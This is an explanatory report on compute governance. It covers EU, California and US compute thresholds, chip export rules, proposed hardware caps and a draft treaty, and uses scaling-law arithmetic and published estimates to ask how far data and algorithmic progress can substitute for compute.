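# Compute governance and its tradeoffs with open data and algorithmic progress

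## What is compute governance, and what has been proposed?

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power it depends on. "Compute" refers to both the chips and the amount of calculation they carry out. A government can measure compute, require companies to report it, limit it, put a price on it or deny it to certain buyers. Some of these measures are already law. The European Union and California impose safety duties on developers of AI models trained with more than a set amount of calculation, and the United States restricts the export of AI chips. Other measures are only proposals, including a draft treaty that would ban training large new models anywhere in the world.

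### Three inputs, and a unit for one of them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers need three technical inputs to make one. Data are the text, images or other examples from which the model learns. Algorithms are the methods that determine the model's structure and how it learns. Compute is the computing power used to run those methods on the data. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call these three the "AI triad" and add human talent as the input behind all of them.

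Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters to improve its predictions, with thousands of chips working together, often for months. Inference is running the finished model, which happens each time somebody asks a question. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in a training run, but popular services answer so many questions that inference uses most of the world's AI compute. Amazon's cloud division once put its share at 90 percent. Nearly all proposals still target training, which happens earlier and in far fewer places. A copy of a finished model can run on relatively few chips, and copies spread by theft or publication, so Sastry and colleagues doubt that regulators could find every place where a dangerous model is in use.

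The usual measure of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, it requires. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. The total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second would then be the car's speed.

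*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of sixteen H100s, an Nvidia chip that is a common reference point in the field. They cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they would complete 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. At that pace, they would need twenty years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in European law, and two hundred years to reach 10²⁶, the figure in California's. A company with 16,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks.

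Developers have spent heavily on such runs because larger runs have produced better models. Scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, show a model's prediction error falling smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew some 350 million times in thirteen years. Chips improved far more slowly, doubling their performance per dollar every two years or more, so most of the growth came from buying more of them. Compute predicts what a model can do less reliably than it predicts the model's error. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored near zero on a test of arithmetic, and the skill appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but a regulator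 who uses compute as a sign of danger has to account for them either way.

### Why compute and not data or algorithms

The standard case for compute as a point of control comes from Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI. They argue that compute has four properties that the other inputs to AI lack or have to a lesser degree: outsiders can detect it, its owner can withhold it, anyone can count it, and few companies make it. They do not endorse any particular policy and say they disagree widely about which would be desirable.

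Regulators can detect large-scale AI computing because it requires large facilities. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling, and the buildings can cover several football fields and need permits and grid connections. Evidence since 2024 supports the case for detection at the largest sites but weakens it for smaller ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) draws on a catalogue by the research institute Epoch AI, which used permits, company documents and satellite images to confirm the locations of large data centers. Those sites held 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could identify the owners of 15.7 million chips but did not necessarily know where the chips were. Satellites reliably find facilities above roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Satellite images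 also don't show what a facility's computers are doing. A regulator needs the operator's records to learn that, which raises questions about customers' privacy.

Access to compute can be withheld because chips are physical goods. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and while one customer is using its capacity, no other customer can. Most AI developers rent their chips from a handful of cloud companies, which gives those companies the same power over their clients. A firm can keep data and algorithms secret, but once they are published, anyone can easily copy them and the firm permanently loses control of them. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high", data "medium" and algorithms "low" on how easily access can be withheld. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Finished models have the same weakness because they are files,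 which is a large part of the argument for acting before training rather than after it.

Chips are easy to count and have published speeds and memory sizes, whereas there is no good unit for measuring a research team's talent. The compute used to develop a particular model is harder to measure than the hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that there is no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data, while the EU also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Two regulators could therefore arrive at different totals for the same model.

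Compute's most unusual property is its concentrated supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Nvidia designed over 90 percent of the graphics processors in data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe much the same bottlenecks in 2026, and add that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. A government with influence over a few firms can therefore affect most of the world's supply. This concentration could weaken, since China was working towards its own chip industry before the American export controls, and critics of the controls fear that they speed up that work.

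### The proposals, from mildest to most severe

The table gives the main measures in order of severity, with their standing at the end of November 2026.

| Measure | Line | What happens above it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer must assess risks and report serious incidents | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developer had to notify the government and share safety-test results | No longer in force |
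| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Developer must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | In force |
| US chip export rule (2026) | Access to about 750 H100s' worth of compute | Exporter needs a licence if the users are companies from listed countries | Issued as an interim final rule |
| Hardware caps | No agreed figure | The chips themselves block the work | Proposal |
| Compute pause button | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP per second, as examples | Training stops | Proposal |
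| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Training is illegal | Proposal |

The EU law, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it against theft, and report incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission can change the threshold without returning to the full Parliament for approval. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) singles out this feature as useful when technology moves fast.

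President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first working compute threshold. It applied to models and to computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, whose owners had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The drafters set the threshold for models with future models in mind, and in February 2024 Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model that had reached it. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, and no federal threshold has replaced it.

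California first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down, run safety tests and undergo annual outside audits. SB 53, which passed a year later and took effect in January 2026, requires disclosure and protects whistleblowers. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that nothing in force sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. That may change, because in September 2026 the governor asked state agencies for recommendations, due by 16 November, on mandatory independent verification and kill switches. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, treat SB 53's implementation as still under way. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating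 the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's under the headings of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The main legal threat to these state laws comes from the federal government. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has sought comment on a statement that some of them conflict with federal rules. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, although one of its sponsors now wants stronger state rules to survive. SB 53 still stands because, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November, none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws has so far been a statute.

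Export controls instead restrict who may have the chips, whatever the size of the model. The United States barred sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organizations in October 2022 and revised the rules a year later, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close that route with a new rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says the rule puts "significantly more scrutiny" on sales to third-party data centers abroad. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that offers more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China and other restricted countries, or to their subsidiaries. This measure is a chip's speed multiplied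 by the length of the numbers it handles, and an H100 scores 15,824. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a facility at the limit could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about five months.

The same rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Chips for American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. The rule also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export regime that the government had already declined to enforce. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that data centers already serving the restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. The rule was to take effect on publication, expected on 19 November, with public comments due 60 days later, so its details could still change.

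Hardware caps would build the limit into the chip instead of setting it by law. One version restricts connections between chips so that they cannot form a cluster above a certain size. Another, offline licensing, allows a chip to work only while it holds a valid licence, but does not require constant contact with the issuing authority. None of the laws above requires such devices, and the devices are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible in months. A year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress.

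The "compute pause button" proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues combines devices of this kind with a worldwide registry of chips, identity checks on buyers, export controls and quotas on chip production. They compare the parts to a tax system, in which a code sets the rates, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors check the returns. Their aim is a standing capacity to halt training above a chosen threshold, and they note that regulatory proposals often cite the two figures in the table. They do not assume that governments are ready to build such a system.

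The most far-reaching proposal is a full draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. From 10²² up to those limits, a developer would have to give inspectors access to its code and data, use only techniques from an approved list, and obtain written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Within 120 days, any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The threshold is sixteen because, by the arithmetic given earlier, a hidden cluster of that size would need two years to reach the forbidden level. The draft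 also restricts some research on algorithms.

The ban would immediately restrict training at a scale companies already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the paper counts between 50 and 100 models already above its limit in mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but companies could not train new ones like them. The paper defends such a low limit on the grounds that nobody knows at what scale danger begins and that a margin gives some protection against better algorithms. It cites precedents such as the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but concedes that the political will for the agreement it proposes does not exist.

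*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) observes that treaty proposals generally set lower limits than legislation does. A training run could be ninety times larger than the draft treaty allows and still fall below California's threshold. Enforcement methods vary less than the limits do. Of the eight detailed proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two would cap chip production.

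### Thresholds and caps

The word "threshold" has two meanings in the literature. In the EU and California, a compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer may proceed only if it reports, tests or discloses. The "Strict Threshold" proposed by Scher and colleagues is a compute cap, an amount that nobody may exceed. Licensing lies between the two, since it forbids an activity until an official approves it. The American export rule and the middle band of the draft treaty both work this way.

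Thresholds and caps differ in how they treat a harmless project that exceeds the limit. Suppose a weather service wants to train a forecasting model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither the EU threshold nor California's would apply, and a model large enough to cross them would require only paperwork and testing. The draft treaty would prohibit the model unless the coalition granted an exemption, which the text allows for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds as a filter that picks out models for further scrutiny, so they can be crude. A cap has to be set accurately because the only further review is through an exemption.

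For this reason, most objections to compute governance apply more strongly to caps. If algorithms improve and a threshold becomes outdated, some capable models go unreported until the regulator lowers it. If a cap becomes outdated, developers can lawfully build the capability it was meant to prevent, and lowering the cap bans something people were previously free to do. Requiring developers to publish a safety plan also restricts expression less than banning them from making the model. Hidden chips and disputed counts are problems for both thresholds and caps. Opponents of thresholds can also point to the draft treaty's timetable, which starts with transparency measures and moves in stages to full prohibition, because registries and reporting rules created for transparency would also be useful for prohibition.

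Three disputes dominate the debate over these measures. The first is whether developers who lack compute can reach the same results with better algorithms and data. If they can, a fixed limit weakens year by year, while any attempt to slow the improvements would burden open research and freely shared datasets. The second is about expression, since artists and writers use AI systems too, and it includes the claim that citizens have a legal right to own and use computing power. The third is whether climate policy's limits on emissions, including permits that companies can trade, are a good model for limits on compute.

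## Can compute, data and algorithms replace one another?

The most common objection to limiting compute is that developers can make up for it with data or algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of enforcement mechanisms, describes falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute governance.

The strong form of the argument is that compute, data and algorithms are fungible, meaning that a developer can replace any amount of one with some amount of another and lose nothing. A company barred from using more compute would then reach the same capability by spending its money on researchers and datasets instead. Whether the argument is sound depends on whether the inputs are fungible.

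Besides making compute thresholds outdated, algorithmic progress could eventually let developers train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. The paper concludes that compute governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) likewise warns that algorithmic progress at its current pace could make compute governance policies ineffective.

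### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use alone. In a bakery, two brands of the same flour are perfect substitutes, because a baker who runs out of one can bake just as many loaves with the other. Flour and yeast are complements, since extra yeast doesn't replace missing flour. Bakers and mixing machines fall in between, because a machine can take over the kneading but somebody still has to shape the loaves and watch the oven.

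Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the cheapest mix of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by one percent and output stays the same. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines and the bakery responds by using 5 percent fewer hours of labor for each hour of machine time, the elasticity is 0.5. For the two brands of flour it is infinite, because the bakery buys only the cheaper brand even if the price difference is tiny. For ingredients in a fixed recipe it is zero.

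In the standard formula, how far one input can replace another depends on whether their elasticity of substitution is below, at or above one. Below one, a shortage of one input limits output no matter how much of the other is available. At exactly one, a producer can offset any cut in one input, short of losing it completely, by using more of the other. Above one, a producer can do without one of the inputs entirely. Strictly fungible inputs have an infinite elasticity, but the objection would already be serious at an elasticity of one.

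### Effective compute

Effective compute is a common unit for comparing better algorithms with a legal limit on compute. It is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If current methods reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute needed in the base year, the gain is 10, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

Suppose a law sets a limit of T physical FLOP, and efficiency then improves by a factor of m. A developer who trains at the limit now reaches the capability that required m × T when the law passed. After a tenfold gain, a model trained at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would match one that once required 10²⁷. To restore the original strictness, the legislature would have to lower the threshold to T/m, or 10²⁵. *The Closing Window* reports published estimates of the yearly gain ranging from threefold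 to sixtyfold, so the speed of this erosion is in dispute.

*Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts, lists three main sources of effective compute: the price of computing, the amount developers spend on it, and better algorithms. Developers who obey a cap on FLOP can't use cheaper chips or a bigger budget to exceed it in a training run. They can still improve their algorithms, so the cap makes better algorithms more valuable to them.

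Treating m as a single number is a simplification. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which used the concept early on, gives a gain of 25 but says this might not represent AI as a whole. It also argues that new capabilities might represent gains of 100 or more. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, adds that the gain may differ between small and large training runs, and that algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they produce new ones. *GATE* still keeps the concept as a useful approximation and notes that the major AI companies use it in planning.

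### What a scaling law implies about raw data

Effective compute shows what an efficiency gain does to a limit. It doesn't show whether simply collecting more text has the same effect. A formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, helps with that question. They trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to more than 400 billion tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. They then fitted this formula to the results:

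L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures the model's error in predicting the next token of a text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the error added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the error added by its limited training. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these two errors shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters removes about a fifth of the error due to size, and doubling the tokens removes about 18 percent of the error due to limited training.

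A second formula gives the compute C, in FLOP:

C = 6ND

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four more.

A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on 360 billion tokens, has a loss of about 2.13, of which 0.205 is due to its size and 0.239 to limited training. This means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 12 percent, against 18 percent for a perfect predictor. Training takes 6 × 5 billion × 360 billion, or about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP.

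If the developer halves the number of parameters, the error due to size rises to 0.259. To keep the same loss, the error due to limited training has to fall to 0.184, which takes about 910 billion tokens. Training then requires about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, 26 percent more than before. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes at the same loss.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
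| 10 billion | 199 billion | 1.20 × 10²² FLOP |
| 5 billion | 360 billion | 1.08 × 10²² FLOP |
| 2.5 billion | 907 billion | 1.36 × 10²² FLOP |
| 1.25 billion | 4.8 trillion | 3.62 × 10²² FLOP |
| Below about 0.5 billion | No amount is enough | None suffices |

The combination that uses the least compute has very close to 5 billion parameters. A developer whose model is too large for its dataset can save compute by using more text. Moving from 10 billion parameters to 5 billion requires 80 percent more tokens but 10 percent less compute. Below that size, processing the additional tokens takes more compute than the smaller model saves. A developer who is already at a legal compute limit and has enough text therefore gains nothing from more text of a similar kind. If a cap halved the available compute to 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, this developer's best achievable loss would rise from 2.13 to about 2.18,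 however much text was available.

Around 2022, developers found that they could save compute by training smaller models on more data. Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, had been trained on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60 percent for Gopher. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate that the new rule for dividing compute between model size and data cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models. The gain came from a better method that happened to use more data, so a developer who already follows the rule cannot make the same saving again.

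Companies nevertheless train far beyond the optimum. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 70B was trained at more than ten times that ratio, and OLMo-7B, an openly documented research model, at 17.5 times. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers do this deliberately to get a small model that is cheap to run. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 2.5-billion-parameter model in the example saves 5 billion FLOP per token. After about 560 billion tokens, the total saving equals the extra compute used in training. Under a cap on training compute, this practice would use up part of a developer's allowance, and the resulting model would be cheaper to run but weaker.

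### How far to trust the formula

The published constants contain errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original training runs by reading positions and colors off a published graph, then refitted the formula. They found that the original team had rounded the constants too coarsely and that its fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected formula is L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

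The correction changes the optimal model size. The published constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. The corrected constants imply about 20. For the example's compute budget of 1.08 × 10²² FLOP, the optimum becomes roughly 9.4 billion parameters and 190 billion tokens. As before the correction, matching that model's performance with half the parameters takes about 2.5 times as many tokens and 26 percent more compute.

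*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) examines another weakness of the original paper, which was ambiguous about how many parameters its models had. The possible counts differ by up to 15 percent, but all of them give a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio is much less certain when extrapolated to the largest models. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, Besiroglu and colleagues find that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with the data.

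The formula's structure may also change, because it adds the two errors together as if model size had no influence on how much a model learns from each token. *Skaling* (2026) links the two, and in one collection of training runs its version had about a third of the original's error when predicting results for larger models. A better formula would change the exact exchange rates in the table, but processing each token would still take compute.

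Parameters and tokens are closer to complements than to perfect substitutes. Their elasticity of substitution, calculated from the formula at the optimum, is about 0.76 with the published constants and 0.74 with the corrected ones. This agrees with the last row of the table, where the model is too small for any amount of text to help.

The elasticity between compute and data is harder to estimate. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) also puts it below one, arguing that no amount of computation can extract information that a dataset doesn't contain. But its formula treats compute and data as separate inputs, whereas in C = 6ND compute depends on the number of tokens. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) treats the question as open because no public source links companies' datasets to their models' performance and to their revenue.

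### Better tokens and better methods

The result changes if the tokens improve. Suppose a developer finds text from which the model learns twice as much per token, so that each token counts double in the formula. The 5-billion-parameter model then needs 180 billion tokens instead of 360 billion. It reaches the same loss with 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP of training compute, half as much as before. The developer who could only reach a loss of 2.18 under the tighter cap could now reach 2.13 within that cap.

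A better algorithm can do the same for parameters. If each parameter counts double, a model with 2.5 billion of them reaches the old loss on 360 billion tokens, again with half the compute. With both improvements, it takes a quarter of the compute. To define effective compute, Ho and colleagues likewise multiply the actual parameters and tokens by factors that grow each year, then calculate compute from the results. The estimate covers any improvement that lets a model learn more from the same resources, including better text.

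The objection is strongest for improvements of this kind, because efficiency and compute multiply each other, giving an elasticity of substitution of one. An efficiency gain by a factor of m exactly offsets a cut in compute to 1/m of its original level, and the formula has no upper limit on m.

Cleaner data could plausibly double the value of a token, at least in a laboratory. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) trained small language models on web text after damaging some of the samples by replacing half their tokens with random ones. Their fitted constants imply that switching from text with half its samples damaged to clean text helps about as much as doubling the number of tokens. Real web pages are rarely scrambled like this, and developers already filter them, so the experiment shows that cleaner data can substitute for more data, but it is a weaker guide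 to how much a large company would gain.

A developer who runs short of text can repeat it or have a model paraphrase it, but neither method saves compute. In the formula used by *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a repeated or paraphrased token is worth at most as much as a fresh one and takes as much compute to process. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the benefit of repetition often declines. These techniques help developers who have spare compute and too little text, whereas a developer under a compute cap is in the opposite position. The upper limit on a token's worth is an assumption of the formula, so text written by a much stronger model could still be worth more than ordinary text. Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, relies on that possibility.

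Developers can also move compute from training to inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model trained below a compute threshold might match one above it if it uses more compute on each question. But a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, might not make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute. Because this method replaces training compute with inference compute, it can get around a limit on training, but a limit on the number of chips would still restrict it.

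### Which data and algorithms the objection needs

Compute, data and algorithms are partial substitutes. Once a developer has enough raw text, adding more cannot replace compute, but better text and better methods can. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), general progress in efficiency makes a threshold less restrictive, but a developer cannot evade one merely by training less, because using less compute with the same algorithms produces a less capable model.

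The objection holds for data only if there is text from which a model learns more per token processed, and which does not itself take a great deal of compute to produce. Larger quantities of ordinary text are not enough.

To replace compute under a legal limit, better algorithms must save compute at the scale the law still permits, and they must help developers reach new capabilities as well as reduce the compute needed for old ones. There may be fewer such methods than past progress suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the innovations it tested give the same proportional saving at every scale, but together these saved less than a factor of ten, roughly a tenth of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Other innovations save more as training runs grow, so their benefits depend on continuing to increase compute. A method that saves a factor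 of ten only in runs of 10²⁶ FLOP is of little use to a developer limited to 10²⁴.

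## How fast does algorithmic progress weaken a fixed compute limit?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Suppose a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, the EU's threshold. Three years from now, developers could match it with 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the slowest of these rates, or with only 4.6 × 10¹⁹ at the fastest, which sixteen H100s could complete in under an hour. The range is wide largely because the estimates measure different things, and which one applies depends partly on how strict the limit is.

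### Estimates from published models

The most familiar estimate of algorithmic progress is a threefold gain in efficiency each year. It comes from the 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who compared how well hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient over the period, or about 2.8-fold a year. The paper covers only pre-training and ends before companies began training models to reason at length before answering, so it doesn't describe current practice. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, gives a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI.

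Ho also acknowledges in the review that the paper wrongly assumed all developers had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimate substantially too high or too low, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

A later estimate uses benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5, from 2025, at 2.65. They then related capability to compute:

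C = k log F + b

C is the model's capability and F is its training compute in FLOP. The constant k determines how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods, including the training data. Estimating k requires families of models that differ in size but not in method. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with twelve models in total. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same rise with compute alone would take about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9), so the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is sixfold a year.

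The result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models alone gives fourfold progress a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give twentyfold, and the researchers cannot explain the difference. Across the three families, the intervals run from 1-fold to 50-fold. Estimating k from all models with known compute gives only 2.7-fold a year, but that method attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute.

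A regulator relying on a fixed limit would want to know how soon others can match a model's capability with less compute once somebody has built it. Neither paper measures this directly. Scher (2025) calls this decline in required compute "catch-up progress" in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher, who is also the first author of the draft treaty, took compute estimates from Epoch's database and capability scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. He divided the index into levels five points apart. For each level, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them. On the median line, the compute required falls 16-fold a year. The mean, weighted toward levels with more data, is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

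Algorithmic progress can weaken a fixed compute limit within months. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, outperformed the company's earlier Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months after the older model's release, with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

But most of Scher's lines pass through only two to eight models, and their slopes range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest, for the 45-point level, starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, but Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Without that level, his weighted mean falls from 57-fold to about 25-fold. In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and that newer models use more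 inference compute. He still agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up. Scher's overall estimate, which takes other research into account, is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) derives the lowest estimate from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which programmers train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model uses at most about 124 million parameters for each token, roughly the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The dataset and target loss are fixed, so almost all the reduction in training compute comes from better training methods. Compared with GPT-2, the reduction is about 30-fold over seven years, or 1.6-fold a year. Adding a rough allowance for better data raises the rate to 2.2-fold a year.

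The contest could overstate progress because some of the winning tricks work only for models of that size. It could also understate progress because it can't measure gains that appear only in larger models.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Performance measured by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | Text prediction | Pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023 |
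| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 38 benchmarks | The most capable models, without distilled ones |
| Scher, 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | Ten benchmarks | The cheapest models to reach a known level, with distilled ones |
| Gundlach, 2026 | 1.6-fold | Text prediction | Small models of fixed size on fixed data |

### Why the estimates differ

Benchmark scores can rise faster than a model's ability to predict text. Developers can add training data that resembles the test questions, which helps less with predicting text in general. They can also improve scores in post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Ho's review estimates that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. None of the estimates fully captures post-training, because companies publish little about how much compute it takes.

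Distillation widens the gap between the compute needed to catch up and the compute needed to advance the frontier. A company can use it to reproduce a capability with little compute, but only after someone has built a stronger model to learn from. Researchers usually count only the compute that trained the distilled model and leave out the compute behind the stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it learned from, with 3 percent of the training compute. Scher includes distilled models because developers who are catching up will use whatever models exist. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main estimate to isolate the effect of a model's own training compute. Including them changed the estimate only from sixfold to fivefold, perhaps because companies often don't disclose distillation and some distilled models were in the main dataset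 anyway.

Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares three estimates that seem to confirm one another independently: Epoch's threefold rate, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold, and a threefold rate from a study of what it costs to run models. Byrnes argues that the last is about inference and mostly reflects distillation, and that Amodei's figure probably counts some gains twice.

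His objection to Epoch's rate concerns the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Suppose developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then built larger ones without changing anything else. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as models grew, Epoch's method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody had improved the algorithms since 2018.

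The two effects are hard to separate reliably because newer models also tend to be larger, though in principle comparing models of different sizes from the same year would separate them. Ho's review accepts that better data and gains from scale each explain part of the measured progress. His best guess for progress across all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, but he stresses that he has little confidence in it.

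### Gains that grow with scale

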